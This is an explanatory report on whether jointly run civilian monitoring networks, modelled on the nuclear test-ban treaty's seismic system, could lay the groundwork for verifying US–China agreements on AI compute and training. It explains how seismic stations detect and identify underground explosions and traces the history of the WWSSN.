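# Shared civilian monitoring networks as groundwork for verifying AI agreements

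## What verifying an agreement takes, for nuclear tests and for AI

A shared civilian monitoring network consists of instruments, data links and data centres that several states run together for a peaceful purpose, such as recording earthquakes. It could also supply evidence about whether those states are keeping an agreement. Verification is how the parties to an agreement judge whether the others are keeping it. Governments that distrust each other usually want some form of verification before they accept limits on a weapon or a technology, because a state that complies may fall behind a rival that cheats.

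Rivals might now want such limits on artificial intelligence (AI) too. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). In November Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Neither government has explained how that would work, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

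Some researchers want rivals to start on the technical work well before there is an agreement to check. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recommends joint testing of monitoring methods before treaty positions harden. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, argues in the Center for Humane Technology's *We Need AI Treaties. This is How We Get Them* that states can build the tools without first agreeing on what to govern. A bolder version of the idea is for rivals to first run harmless technical systems together, which might give them the measuring ability and working trust that an AI agreement would later need.

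The main precedent is the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 (CTBT), which bans all nuclear explosions. To verify compliance, the CTBTO, an organisation in Vienna, is building the International Monitoring System (IMS), a planned network of 16 laboratories and 321 stations that record ground tremors, underwater sound, very low-pitched sound in the air and airborne radioactivity. The CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025) counted 301 stations in place by the end of June 2025. The stations send their data to an International Data Centre, which processes them and sends the results to member states. The network also helps to reduce earthquake risk, as the Seismological Society of America noted in *The Capability to Monitor the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) Should be Expanded* (2023). The system runs provisionally because the treaty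 is not in force. Entry into force requires ratification by 44 listed states, and nine of those ratifications are missing. According to European Interest's *Nuclear weapons monitor warns over risk of escalation*, the United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have not ratified the treaty, India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed it, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023.

### From a rule to a response

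Verification requires a rule, an observable sign that somebody has broken it, an instrument that detects the sign, a judgement about what the reading means, and a response, with each part depending on the one before it.

The test ban treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions. An underground explosion shakes the ground and may leak radioactive gas, and IMS stations can record both. Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, wrote in an essay published by APLN (2026), an Asia-Pacific network on nuclear disarmament, that the stations can detect explosions equal to 500 tonnes of TNT or more. The treaty also bans explosions below that limit, even one of five tonnes, and governments have to decide how to deal with the gap. The International Data Centre gives them data but does not judge whether a state has broken the treaty. A state with a suspicion could seek an explanation through the treaty's procedure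 for consultation and clarification, though Open Nuclear Network (2024) points out that states could also misuse this procedure.

The test-ban talks of 1963 already showed how political the judgement can be. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had offered three on-site inspections a year as part of a complete test ban, and the United States was asking for seven. Inspections had a technical purpose, because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but no instrument reading determined how many were needed. Daley treats each number as a political decision about how much doubt a government should accept. The two sides failed to agree on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

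A response to a violation has to come in time, and for AI the time available may shrink as an agreement ages. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development by a leading country and a follower six months behind it. Both keep adding chips during the pause, so a country that secretly restarted would advance faster the longer the pause had lasted. The follower would need 12 months to catch the frozen leader at the start of the pause, but only 5.74 months after two years. Under Gan's assumptions about what each side gains and what monitoring costs, both countries have reason to keep the pact only while this catch-up time stays above 6.89 months, which it does until month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to month 31.8. The scenario is illustrative, so the exact figures matter less than the trend, which is that monitoring that gives enough warning in the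 first year of a pause may be too slow by the third.

Proposals for AI do not always cover what should follow detection. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of verification and enforcement mechanisms, stops at detection and lists the missing response among its limitations.

For the Trump–Xi understanding on military AI, verification fails at a much earlier step. The understanding contains a rule, but it is hard to think of anything visible from outside a command post that would show whether a person or a program had made a decision.

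### Three sources of evidence

States can get evidence of compliance in three ways. National technical means are a state's own satellites, sensors and intelligence, which it uses to watch others without their help. A shared network gives every member the same readings. On-site inspection places people at the site being monitored. For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched every truck that left the gate (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026, *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*).

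The designers of the test ban planned to use all of these methods. The American Institute of Physics carried a statement in which two societies of earth scientists listed national intelligence, the IMS together with on-site inspections, and the work of independent scientists, and expressed confidence in the combination. On-site inspections remain unavailable until the treaty enters into force. Meanwhile, the United States does its own monitoring, also uses IMS data, and pays about 20% of the CTBTO's operating expenses, according to later revisions of the American Geophysical Union's *Position Statement on Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1999).

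Who owns the evidence matters as much as how good it is. A satellite image may satisfy the government that took it, but other governments have to trust its account of what the image shows, and it may not want to reveal how good its cameras are. Both the accuser and the accused can examine a shared record. An inspection gives the closest look, but it requires letting a rival into places that hold unrelated secrets.

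There is less precedent for two rivals sharing a monitoring network than the IMS alone would suggest. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. Where a treaty had only two parties, they inspected each other in 95% of cases. Almost all international inspectorates were in treaties with many members, and they used remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of states inspecting each other. If that pattern holds, a deal between Washington and Beijing alone would rely more on mutual inspection, as at Votkinsk, than on a shared network like the IMS.

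In the same dataset, every clause that protects national technical means from interference appears in a two-party treaty. That finding may depend on how the researchers classified clauses, since *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft US–China agreement, cites similar language in Article IV of the CTBT, which is a multilateral treaty.

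### What an AI agreement would restrict

Large AI models run on specialised chips, many of them graphics processing units (GPUs), which companies install by the thousand in data centres with heavy power supplies and cooling. Training creates or changes a model, and inference runs a finished one, for instance to answer a question. Compute means the chips and the processing they do for either purpose, and engineers measure that processing in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. A leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run, as Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window*. Copying a model is easier still, because the weights (the numbers that make up the model) take up about one terabyte for the top openly available models and fit on a portable drive.

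This is why many proposals aim at training. The mildest is advance notice, which the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes: a developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company renting out the chips would check the notice before granting access. Barnett analyses a stricter regime, in which states prohibit training above a compute threshold, gather all large clusters of chips into monitored data centres and restrict research that would make the threshold useless, while people keep using existing models. A pause is stricter still. In Plan A, an AI Futures Project scenario that Gan uses as a test case, the United States and China stop frontier development in 2035 and restart in 2040, with inspectors counting chips in between.

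Other rules would govern how AI is used. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of requiring tests, before a new model is widely deployed, of whether it makes weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain.

Compute attracts attention because the other ingredients of AI, data and algorithms, are easy to copy and hard to track. Chips are physical and countable, and one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board. But compute is only a proxy for what a model can do, which is governments' real concern. Barnett collects estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. To keep that ability out of reach for two years, a cap would have to drop to 1/9 of its starting level on the low estimate and 1/3,600 on the high one.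 Inspectors also can't tell what an owner is doing from the chips alone, since most chips that run models can also train them. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) raises this difficulty with claims to be doing only inference.

Daley's model agreement shows how verification might work for AI. The United States and China would declare any training run above a set amount of computation and carry it out under monitoring. Laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters would keep tamper-evident records of chip use. A jointly governed secretariat would compare those records with chip inventories and request access where they did not match. The two governments would agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach and on the consequences, such as closer inspection or loss of market access.

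Much of this is checking paperwork, which makes nuclear testing a weaker comparison. Baker and colleagues divide AI verification into confirming that declared uses of compute match what their owners say, and confirming that no undeclared uses exist. A test ban involves no declarations of permitted explosions, because it permits none. The signal from an explosion also crosses borders whether or not the host country agrees. For this reason, *From Particles to Policy* (2026), which is about solar geoengineering, describes the IMS as shared infrastructure and not an audit layer on top of national accounts; Daley's secretariat would be such a layer.

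Outsiders can see that a large data centre exists, but they cannot reliably learn in detail what it is computing. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude that unilateral methods are of limited use for checking rules on computation, and that the state being checked must actively help. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) goes further, arguing that arms control relies on physical measurements that experts can validate, and that AI has no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes in advance. That seems right about a model's abilities but too pessimistic about compute, which uses power and occupies buildings. Even so, AI monitoring would depend more on the monitored state's consent than seismic monitoring does.

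Harack and colleagues also rate kinds of agreement by how well states could verify them. They think states could already verify agreements to pool resources for a common goal. Rules on data-centre computation cannot be verified now, in their view, but could be after about five years of serious effort. Even then, they expect only limited verification of AI-enabled weapons. Shared civilian systems are a form of pooling, so the proposal would have rivals practise on the kind of agreement that is easiest to verify, in the hope that this helps them with harder kinds.

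### Measurement and trust

That hope contains two claims, and one could be true without the other.

One claim for shared civilian systems is that they build measurement capacity. Evidence for it would include methods, instruments or trained people that came from civilian work and that a treaty's monitoring later relied on. A fall in the detection threshold (the smallest event a network can reliably detect) over a series of joint trials would also support the claim, as would scientists from opposing states reading the same data the same way. The claim would be weaker if national intelligence programmes would have reached the same ability alone, or if the civilian system measured something with little bearing on the forbidden act. For example, engineers who run a joint computing project might learn a great deal about operating data centres without learning how to find hidden ones.

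The claim that shared systems build trust needs more care, because "trust" can mean confidence in a set of readings or belief in another government's good faith. Seismologists in Moscow and Washington can agree on what a recording shows while their governments still distrust each other. Confidence in the readings may be enough. It affects the judgement step in the chain, where a government decides how much remaining doubt it can accept, and the government's willingness to admit instruments at all. The claim is stronger if joint work led a state to give a rival access it had previously refused, or if a state accepted a reading that went against its interests. Stations that kept sending data through a political crisis would also support it. The claim is weaker if access came only after leaders had already decided on a treaty, or ended as soon as relations soured.

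Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, says in the Center for Humane Technology interview that a network of some 300 stations allowed states to ban underground tests. But the commission that builds the IMS dates from November 1996, two months after the treaty opened for signature, so the network in its present form cannot have brought the treaty about. Earlier joint trials might have. Daley points to the Group of Scientific Experts, an intergovernmental body that spent two decades testing ideas later used in the treaty's verification system, as evidence that shared testing can come before political agreement. That order does not show that the testing caused the agreement, because governments that already want an agreement are also the most likely to pay for joint stations. Daley also grants that verification cannot create a common interest where none exists. Stronger evidence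 would be a negotiator who dropped a demand because of a joint result, or a government that changed its position after its scientists had worked with the other side's.

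## How seismic networks detect and identify an explosion

The claim that civilian systems build the ability to measure is easiest to check in seismology, the study of earthquakes and other ground vibrations. Seismic stations make up 170 of the IMS's 321 planned stations and are its main means of detecting underground tests. North Korea's sixth nuclear test, on 3 September 2017, is a convenient example because it was large and the CTBTO published its results stage by stage.

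### From ground motion to a bulletin

An underground explosion sends out several kinds of wave. P-waves are the fastest. They travel through the Earth, pushing and pulling the rock along their direction of travel, as sound does in air. S-waves also travel through the Earth, at about 60% of the speed of P-waves, and shake the rock sideways. Surface waves spread along the ground. A seismometer records all of these waves, along with a constant background of small vibrations, as one continuous trace.

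Software at the International Data Centre searches each station's trace for signals that stand out from the background and stores their arrival time, size and direction, according to the CTBTO's *Waveform data processing and analysis*. *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), a National Research Council review for the US government, estimates that a good station may register tens or even hundreds of signals a day. With so many signals, a single detection is very weak evidence of an explosion.

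In 1957 the United States set off RAINIER, an underground test in Nevada with a yield of 1.7 kilotons (a kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT). The Atomic Energy Commission announced that instruments had detected it no farther than 250 miles (about 400 km) away. After scientists protested, it changed the figure to 3,700 km, based on a recording from Alaska. But *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) points out that this recording shows numerous signals of about the same size within 24 hours.

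The software has to work out which signals at different stations came from the same event, a step seismologists call association. Signals that belong together have arrival times consistent with a single place and time of origin. To locate the event, the software starts with a guess at its latitude, longitude, depth and time, and calculates when the waves should have reached each station. It compares these times with the recorded ones and adjusts the guess until the mismatch is as small as possible.

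Estimates of an event's location and depth depend on the assumed speed of waves through the rock. When the United States exploded a 3-kiloton device in New Mexico in 1961, seismologists put its depth at about 130 km, but it was actually around 350 metres. Nobody can drill to 130 km, so the rules proposed at the time would have classed the explosion as an earthquake based on that estimate. Better models of the Earth have since reduced such errors, and analysts now publish an ellipse within which the event very probably lies. The test ban treaty limits an on-site inspection to 1,000 square kilometres, so inspectors would need an ellipse no bigger than that.

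The first automatic detection of North Korea's September 2017 nuclear test used 36 seismic stations. Software issued a first list of events after about an hour and refined it at four and six hours, according to the CTBTO's *September 2017 DPRK Nuclear Test* (2017), though another CTBTO page gives two, six and twelve hours for the same three lists. The later lists draw on more stations. The 50 primary stations send data continuously, and the 120 auxiliary stations send theirs on request once the primary network has detected something.

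Human analysts then check every event on the third list, because the software sometimes merges two events, splits one in two or builds an event out of unrelated signals. Qorbani, Wang and colleagues report in *25 Years of Seismic, Hydroacoustic, and Infrasound Data Analysis at the CTBTO* that from June 1999 to May 2023 the third list contained 1.27 million events and the analysts' Reviewed Event Bulletin contained 760,000. Analysts also add events that the software missed, so they must have thrown out more than the difference of about 510,000.

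The reviewed bulletin for the North Korean test came out two days after it. By then 131 seismic stations had contributed data, and the ellipse marking the test's estimated location had shrunk to 109 square kilometres. The network had also detected a second, much smaller event at about the same spot, eight and a half minutes after the first. This second event was not an explosion, and the CTBTO later found mounting evidence that it was the collapse of the cavity left by the test.

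### Magnitude and yield

Seismologists measure the size of an event in more than one way. The body-wave magnitude, mb, comes from the P-wave:

mb = log10(A/T) + corrections

Here A is the size of the ground movement in the first four seconds of the P-wave, and T is the period of that movement, usually about a second. The corrections account for distance, depth and differences between stations. The scale is logarithmic, so one unit means a tenfold difference in amplitude.

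Analysts average magnitude readings from many stations because uncorrected readings of the same event can differ by a full unit or more. Even corrected readings scatter by at least 0.3, according to the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997). The first estimate for North Korea's 2017 test was 5.8, which the CTBTO revised to 6.1. The US Geological Survey put it closer to 6.3, as WBGO (2017) reported.

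To get from magnitude to yield (Y, in kilotons), seismologists fit a line to past tests whose yields they know:

mb = a + b × log10(Y)

The National Research Council uses a = 4.45 and b = 0.75 for hard rock that carries P-waves well. These values come from the main Soviet test site, in eastern Kazakhstan. The value of a is lower where the rock absorbs more of the signal, as in Nevada.

For one kiloton the logarithm is zero, so the magnitude is 4.45. For half a kiloton the logarithm is −0.30 and the magnitude is 4.22. For 150 kilotons, the limit in an earlier treaty between the superpowers, the logarithm is 2.18 and the magnitude is 6.08. Multiplying the yield by 300 therefore raises the magnitude by less than two units.

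The slope is below 1 partly because states buried bigger bombs deeper to keep the radioactivity in. Explosions of different sizes at the same depth would give a slope of 1. The council uses that steeper slope for very small explosions, since nobody is likely to bury them as shallowly as the 0.75 slope implies. With a slope of 1, a half-kiloton explosion would have a magnitude of 4.15.

When the formula is used to estimate yield from magnitude, small errors in magnitude become large errors in yield. An error of 0.3 units changes the yield by a factor of 2.5. For the 2017 test, the CTBTO's magnitude of 6.1 gives a yield of about 160 kilotons, and the Geological Survey's 6.3 gives about 290. A gap that large would make it hard to verify a treaty that capped yields. The exact yield matters less under a ban on all explosions, where the harder problem is deciding whether an event was an explosion.

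### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

The experts who met in Geneva in 1958 hoped to identify explosions by the first movement of the P-wave. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, so the ground should move up first at every station. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, so the ground should move down first at some stations. The reasoning was correct, but the method proved unreliable because P-waves often emerge gradually from the background, which hides the direction of the first movement. Distance also makes it harder to tell earthquakes from explosions. Far-off stations typically record only upward first movements from earthquakes near Lop Nor, China's test site, according to an appendix to the National Research Council's 2012 report.

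A better method compares different waves. The surface-wave magnitude, Ms, is a logarithmic measure of surface waves with a period of about 20 seconds. If an earthquake and an explosion have the same mb, the explosion usually has a much lower Ms. The National Research Council's 1997 report compares an American test called Kearsarge with an earthquake at nearby Yucca Mountain, both recorded in Pasadena, California. They measured 5.6 and 5.7 on a local magnitude scale, which relies on short-period waves, but the earthquake's surface waves were about ten times as large as the explosion's.

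An explosion makes weaker surface waves than an earthquake with a P-wave of the same strength, mainly because its source is smaller and briefer. An earthquake breaks rock along a surface that is large compared with the cavity an explosion makes, and the break takes longer, so more of its energy goes into long-period waves. An explosion is a short, sharp push that makes a strong P-wave and little else. It also pushes equally in all directions, which is an inefficient way to make surface waves.

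In the early 1960s, seismologists compared explosions with earthquakes and found that earthquakes usually produce larger surface waves, as Richards and Zavales recount. In a 1963 study of more than 100 earthquakes and 35 explosions, most of the earthquakes produced surface waves five to ten times as large as the biggest from explosions of similar size. In later results from Nevada, the average difference was 0.8 magnitude units, or a factor of about six.

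Comparing body-wave magnitude (mb) with surface-wave magnitude (Ms) works well for large events and badly for small ones. Surface waves with a 20-second period are hard to measure when mb is below 4.0 to 4.5, which in hard rock means explosions of about a kiloton or less. Fewer stations record small events, so analysts have fewer readings to average. Both magnitudes also vary for reasons unrelated to the type of source, such as the kind of rock around an explosion, and with little data one unusual reading can skew the result.

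Depth helps resolve many of the doubtful cases, since an event more than 10 km down is unlikely to be an explosion. In a study that Richards and Zavales cite, 90% of all events of magnitude 4.5 and above could be classified as earthquakes because they were deeper than 30 km or more than 25 km out to sea, and the surface-wave comparison resolved the rest. But depth doesn't help where earthquakes are shallow, as most near the Nevada test site are.

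For smaller events, seismologists now rely on regional stations, those within about 1,600 km. These record high-frequency P-waves and S-waves that fade over longer distances. An explosion makes large P-waves and small S-waves, and an earthquake usually does the reverse. Recordings of North Korea's first test in 2006 and a nearby earthquake from 2002, both made at the same South Korean station, show the contrast clearly. The National Research Council gives examples in which the ratio of P-wave to S-wave size identifies explosions of only a few tons.

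A difficult case shows how the methods work together. On 13 March 2003 an event of magnitude 4.3 occurred near Lop Nor, and data from distant stations were not enough to identify it. Special studies then found that its ratio of P-waves to S-waves looked like an earthquake's. The first movement at Urumqi, a Chinese station about 250 km from the test site, was downward. Echoes from the surface gave its depth, and a model of the whole recording pointed to a slipping fault, as did some of the surface-wave measurements. Together these results were more convincing than any single test would have been. The council estimates that fewer than about one such problem event occurs each year.

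The CTBTO itself does only limited work to identify explosions. After it publishes the reviewed bulletin, its software removes events that look natural and lists the rest in a second bulletin. *Statistical Comparison between the SSEB and the REB*, by Villagrán, Mialle and Graham, breaks down the 34,000 to 39,000 events in a typical year. The software screens out about 32%. It does not consider another 35% because they are below magnitude 3.5, and it lacks the data to score 19%. It scores the remaining 14% but cannot dismiss them.

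About two-thirds of all events, more than 20,000 a year, stay on the list of possibly suspicious events, mostly because they are small or poorly recorded. The software calculates the ratio of P-waves to S-waves, but the screening doesn't use it because member states' experts worried that it might screen out a real explosion. That seems a sensible precaution for an automatic filter, but it means that the shared system does not use one of the best tools for small events, and governments that want an answer have to apply it themselves. The screened bulletin has 15 subscriptions, compared with 117 for the reviewed one.

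### How small an explosion the network can detect

Seismologists usually define the detection threshold as the magnitude at which an event has a 90% chance of registering at three or more stations, enough to estimate a location. With 38 primary stations sending data in 2007, the IMS had a threshold of magnitude 3.8 worldwide and 3.4 across Europe, Asia, North Africa and North America, according to the National Research Council. Those magnitudes correspond to explosions of 220 and 90 tons of TNT in rock that carries seismic waves well, and 560 and 220 tons in rock that carries them poorly.

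The official figure of 500 tonnes is more cautious. In a CTBTO (2026) statement of 6 February, Floyd applied it to detecting explosions. In another CTBTO (2026) statement on 17 February, Floyd made the stronger claim that it applied to identifying events consistent with a nuclear explosion. The Seismological Society of America gives a more conservative threshold of magnitude 4, or about a kiloton, anywhere in the world. These figures conflict less than they appear to, because they reflect different allowances for geology and a worldwide guarantee has to hold for the southern oceans, where seismic coverage is thinnest.

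A network can lower its detection threshold by reducing noise or by placing sensors closer to the source. An array, which is a group of seismometers spread over a few kilometres or more, reduces noise. Analysts shift its recordings in time to align the signal, then add them together, which strengthens the signal and partly cancels the background. If the noise at each sensor is independent, 25 sensors improve the signal-to-noise ratio fivefold, which lowers the threshold by 0.7 magnitude units. The time shifts also show the direction the wave came from.

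Norway was a pioneer of seismic arrays. Its first, paid for by the United States and complete by 1970, was 110 km across. A much smaller one followed in 1985, designed for high frequencies and events up to 3,000 km away. It became the model for arrays in other countries, according to *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, a history by Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna of the institute that runs Norway's arrays.

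Using stations closer to the explosion improves detection even more. According to the National Research Council, regional data improve sensitivity by as much as a factor of ten in many continental areas, and the detection threshold is about 20 tons in places that the United States watches closely.

Monitoring of Russia's Arctic test site at Novaya Zemlya benefits from both. On one day in February 1998, background noise at a single array in southern Norway would have hidden any event at the site below about magnitude 2.9. The threshold was 2.2 for an array on Spitsbergen and about 1.8 for four arrays together. Over a longer period, it was between 2.0 and 2.5, equivalent to an explosion of 5 to 15 tons in hard rock.

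The IMS does not make full use of those instruments. Spitsbergen is usually the most sensitive station for Novaya Zemlya, but the treaty lists it as an auxiliary station, so the data centre consults it only after other stations have detected an event. Norwegian scientists can use its data continuously and detect smaller events than the shared system does, so a network's detection threshold evidently depends on its rules as well as its equipment.

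An event below the detection threshold may register at one station or none. Only one station, in Kazakhstan, recorded two tiny events in western China in June 2020 that are now the subject of a political dispute. JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026) reports that the Norwegian institute NORSAR could not determine their exact location or rule out small earthquakes.

All these figures assume an explosion packed tightly into rock, which is their main limitation. American and Russian experiments have shown that an explosion in a large underground cavity shakes the ground less, so a test there could be larger than the detection threshold and still go unnoticed. The Seismological Society of America considers this credible only for states with long testing experience, and only up to one or two kilotons. It adds that no state could count on hiding a series of tests.

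### The six North Korean tests

North Korea is the only state known to have tested nuclear weapons since 1998, and the IMS detected all six of its tests. The yields below come from putting each magnitude into the hard-rock formula.

| Date | Magnitude (mb) | Yield from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 4.1 | 0.3–0.4 kilotons |
| 25 May 2009 | 4.5 | 1.2 kilotons |
| 12 February 2013 | 4.9 | 4 kilotons |
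| 6 January 2016 | similar to 2013 | about 4 kilotons |
| 9 September 2016 | about 5 | about 5 kilotons |
| 3 September 2017 | 6.1 | about 160 kilotons |

The yield estimates are rough, because North Korea has not disclosed how deep it buried the bombs or in what conditions. American intelligence put the 2006 test below a kiloton, which is consistent with the formula, and the 2009 test at "a few kilotons", which is more than the formula gives.

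The number of IMS stations that detected North Korea's nuclear tests rose from 22 in 2006 to 61 in 2009 and 96 in 2013. The CTBTO's *2013 DPRK Nuclear Test* attributes the increase both to new stations and to the greater size of the 2013 explosion, so only part of the increase reflects a better network.

North Korea's 2006 test is the most informative, since it was under a kiloton and in a place where nobody had tested before. The surface-wave comparison separated the 2006 and 2009 tests from earthquakes less cleanly than it had separated earlier tests elsewhere, but the ratio of P-waves to S-waves at regional stations separated them well. Seismic waves cannot show whether an explosion was nuclear or chemical, so the CTBTO needs traces of radioactive gas to determine that.

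North Korea was also a fairly easy case because it announced its tests and has few natural earthquakes. One above magnitude 4 occurs there only once every few years, compared with about once a week in Iran.

### Why monitors need ordinary earthquakes

In 1959 the US Air Force seismologist Carl Romney told Congress that an estimated 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from a 5-kiloton explosion. By the early 1970s it was clear that the true number was about zero, according to Richards and Zavales. The error came partly from poor knowledge of how often earthquakes occur. Romney assumed about 20,000 a year worldwide of magnitude 4 or more, but the modern figure is about 7,500. Hundreds of unexplained events a year would have made a strong case for frequent inspections, the issue that divided the two sides.

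A government can use a good count of earthquakes to estimate how many false alarms to expect. The count becomes more important as the detection threshold is lowered, because each drop of one magnitude unit brings in about ten times as many events. Worldwide, about 21 earthquakes a day exceed magnitude 4, and about 210 exceed magnitude 3.

Analysts also need records of earthquakes from the region they are watching. The path through the Earth's crust changes the ratio of P-waves to S-waves, so a value that indicates an explosion in one place may be normal for earthquakes in another. One study compared 27 earthquakes near China's Lop Nor test site with six nuclear explosions recorded before China stopped testing. At high frequencies, the explosions had consistently higher ratios than most of the earthquakes. Using that comparison, seismologists could identify every event of magnitude 3.4 or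 above near the site from 2000 to 2008 as an earthquake.

The Middle East, where nobody has tested a nuclear weapon, was at first a serious problem for monitoring because it has so many earthquakes. Researchers used those earthquakes to learn how the region's rock distorts seismic signals, and the usual methods now work there too. They have also used earthquake waves to map wave speeds under Eurasia, which helps them locate seismic events more accurately.

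Most of this material comes from people who monitor or study earthquakes. China, Japan and South Korea run dense seismic networks because they fear earthquakes, and their researchers used them to analyse the North Korean tests. A National Research Council panel noted in 1995 that nuclear monitoring, earthquake monitoring and basic research have different agencies and budgets but all start from continuous recordings of ground motion. It also noted that nuclear monitors lose interest in an event once they know it is an earthquake, while earthquake scientists want precise details of events of every size. Nuclear monitors alone would have had little reason to build the earthquake catalogue that their judgements depend on.

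Civilian catalogues around North Korea deliberately leave out most mine blasts, because their main use is to assess earthquake risk. That is a gap, since a mine blast resembles a small nuclear test more closely than any earthquake does, and mining companies use several million tons of chemical explosives a year.

A team led by Rebecca Rodd at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory recorded two weeks of activity around a chemical test explosion in Nevada in 2019, and an analyst sorted the events by hand. EarthScope's *Nuclear explosion monitoring gets a new dataset* reports that 399 of the 485 events were certain or probable earthquakes and 25 were explosions.

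That imbalance matters more as software takes over parts of the work. *Implementation of Machine Learning Algorithms for Seismic Events Classification* (2025) uses seven algorithms to distinguish earthquakes from collapses and from chemical and nuclear explosions in recordings from an open civilian archive. Stuart Russell and Nimar Arora of the University of California, Berkeley, developed NET-VISA, a program that groups signals into events using rules from physics and patterns learned from past data. In *Trustworthy AI Systems*, Tomuta, the International Data Centre's software chief, lists the dominance of natural events in the training data as a risk and recommends targeted tests to make sure the program does not miss man-made ones.

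Civilian data alone would not have been enough, because the magnitude–yield formula and the explosion readings at Lop Nor both rest on nuclear explosions of known yield, which weapons programmes supplied. Earthquake science supplied the much larger body of ordinary events. Without those, an analyst could detect a suspicious signal but would struggle to say what made it suspicious.

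## Earthquake research as a reason to host monitoring stations

In the late 1950s, most earthquake records useful for monitoring a test ban were hard to obtain and harder to compare. Only a few tens of institutions worldwide practised seismology, and they recorded on paper that outsiders rarely saw. According to the National Academies' *Early History of Seismic Networks and Instrumentation*, accurate timing became practical only when crystal clocks spread after the Second World War, and most observatories still lacked properly calibrated instruments when the war ended. If one station recorded a large wave and another a small one, a seismologist could not be sure whether the difference came from the ground or the instruments.

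During the 1960s the United States fixed much of this by supplying identical equipment to about 120 stations, most of them in other countries. Together they formed the World-Wide Standardized Seismograph Network (WWSSN). Host institutions wanted to study earthquakes, while the US Department of Defense paid for the equipment because it wanted to detect nuclear tests.

### The Berkner panel and Vela Uniform

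The idea came out of the test-ban talks. In 1958, experts from East and West met in Geneva and outlined a control system. *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* (Barth, 1998) describes how American and Soviet scientists of the period nevertheless split along national lines over instruments, theories and data. American underground tests in the autumn of 1958 showed that the Geneva system would monitor underground explosions less well than the experts had thought. At the State Department's request, President Eisenhower's science adviser appointed a panel to find improvements. Its chairman was Lloyd Berkner, a physicist who helped to organise international geophysical research and campaigned for better American surveillance of military rivals. Its members included Carl Romney, the Air Force seismologist who overestimated the number of suspicious Soviet earthquakes.

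The panel met on 6 and 7 January 1959. Its conclusions, then confidential, are in the State Department's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement*. One proposal was to study slow surface waves, which by a conservative estimate would let analysts identify as earthquakes 25% of the natural events at least as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion. Another was to place unmanned stations 170 km apart between the manned stations of the Geneva plan. This would have required 35 unmanned stations for each manned one. The equipment alone would have cost $10,000 to $30,000 per station, and each station would have needed a visit every month or two. The panel warned that a host might occasionally feed the unmanned stations false signals.

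The panel's last and much simpler recommendation was to equip the world's existing seismic stations with the new instruments the Geneva experts had proposed. The panel wanted this done within a year, even if the United States had to do it alone. Unlike the unmanned stations, this needed neither a treaty nor Soviet consent.

The panel also complained that governments had supported seismology less than many other sciences, and it argued for more research in a separate report that spring. On 2 September 1959 the Department of Defense responded with a research programme called Vela, funded through its Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA). One part, Vela Uniform, dealt with underground explosions. According to the National Research Council, Vela aimed to lower the detection threshold, find better ways to identify explosions and develop methods for on-site inspection. It spent $202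 million on seismology before 1970. Only about $9 million of Vela's money went to the standardised network.

ARPA left installing and running the network to the Coast and Geodetic Survey, a civilian agency in the Department of Commerce that already ran seismic observatories. A National Research Council committee guided the design. The first station opened in Albuquerque, New Mexico, in October 1961. About 90 were working by the end of 1963, and the network was essentially complete by 1967. Counts of its stations range from 115 to 123. The US Geological Survey counted 115, in 61 countries and territories, in *A decade of international cooperation brings a standard seismic point of view* (1971).

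### What a standard station changed

The committee chose proven instruments that needed no further development. Each station had six seismometers, three for fast vibrations with periods of about a second and three for slow ones with periods of 15 seconds or more. Each set measured vertical movement and movement in two horizontal directions. Recording fast and slow vibrations separately suppressed a strong natural background with periods of about 3 to 9 seconds, which would otherwise have covered much of the record.

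The slow instruments were a type called Press-Ewing. *Maurice Ewing, Frank Press, and the long-period seismographs at Lamont and Caltech* (2014) recounts that scientists at Columbia University's Lamont Geological Observatory developed the design in the early 1950s with Defense Department money and used it both to study the structure of the Earth and to detect underground bomb tests. *The Genesis of the Global Seismographic Network* (2019) adds that the network's designers shaped the response of its instruments to pick up surface waves from very small events, so that the comparison with P-waves would work at lower magnitudes. The military purpose therefore influenced the hardware but did not make it worse for earthquake research, which also needs good recordings of surface waves.

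Timing also improved. A P-wave travels several kilometres a second, so a clock that is a few seconds off can badly distort an estimate of where the wave began. Each station had a crystal clock accurate to one part in ten million, so it drifted by less than a hundredth of a second a day. Every 12 hours the equipment printed a radio time signal directly onto the record.

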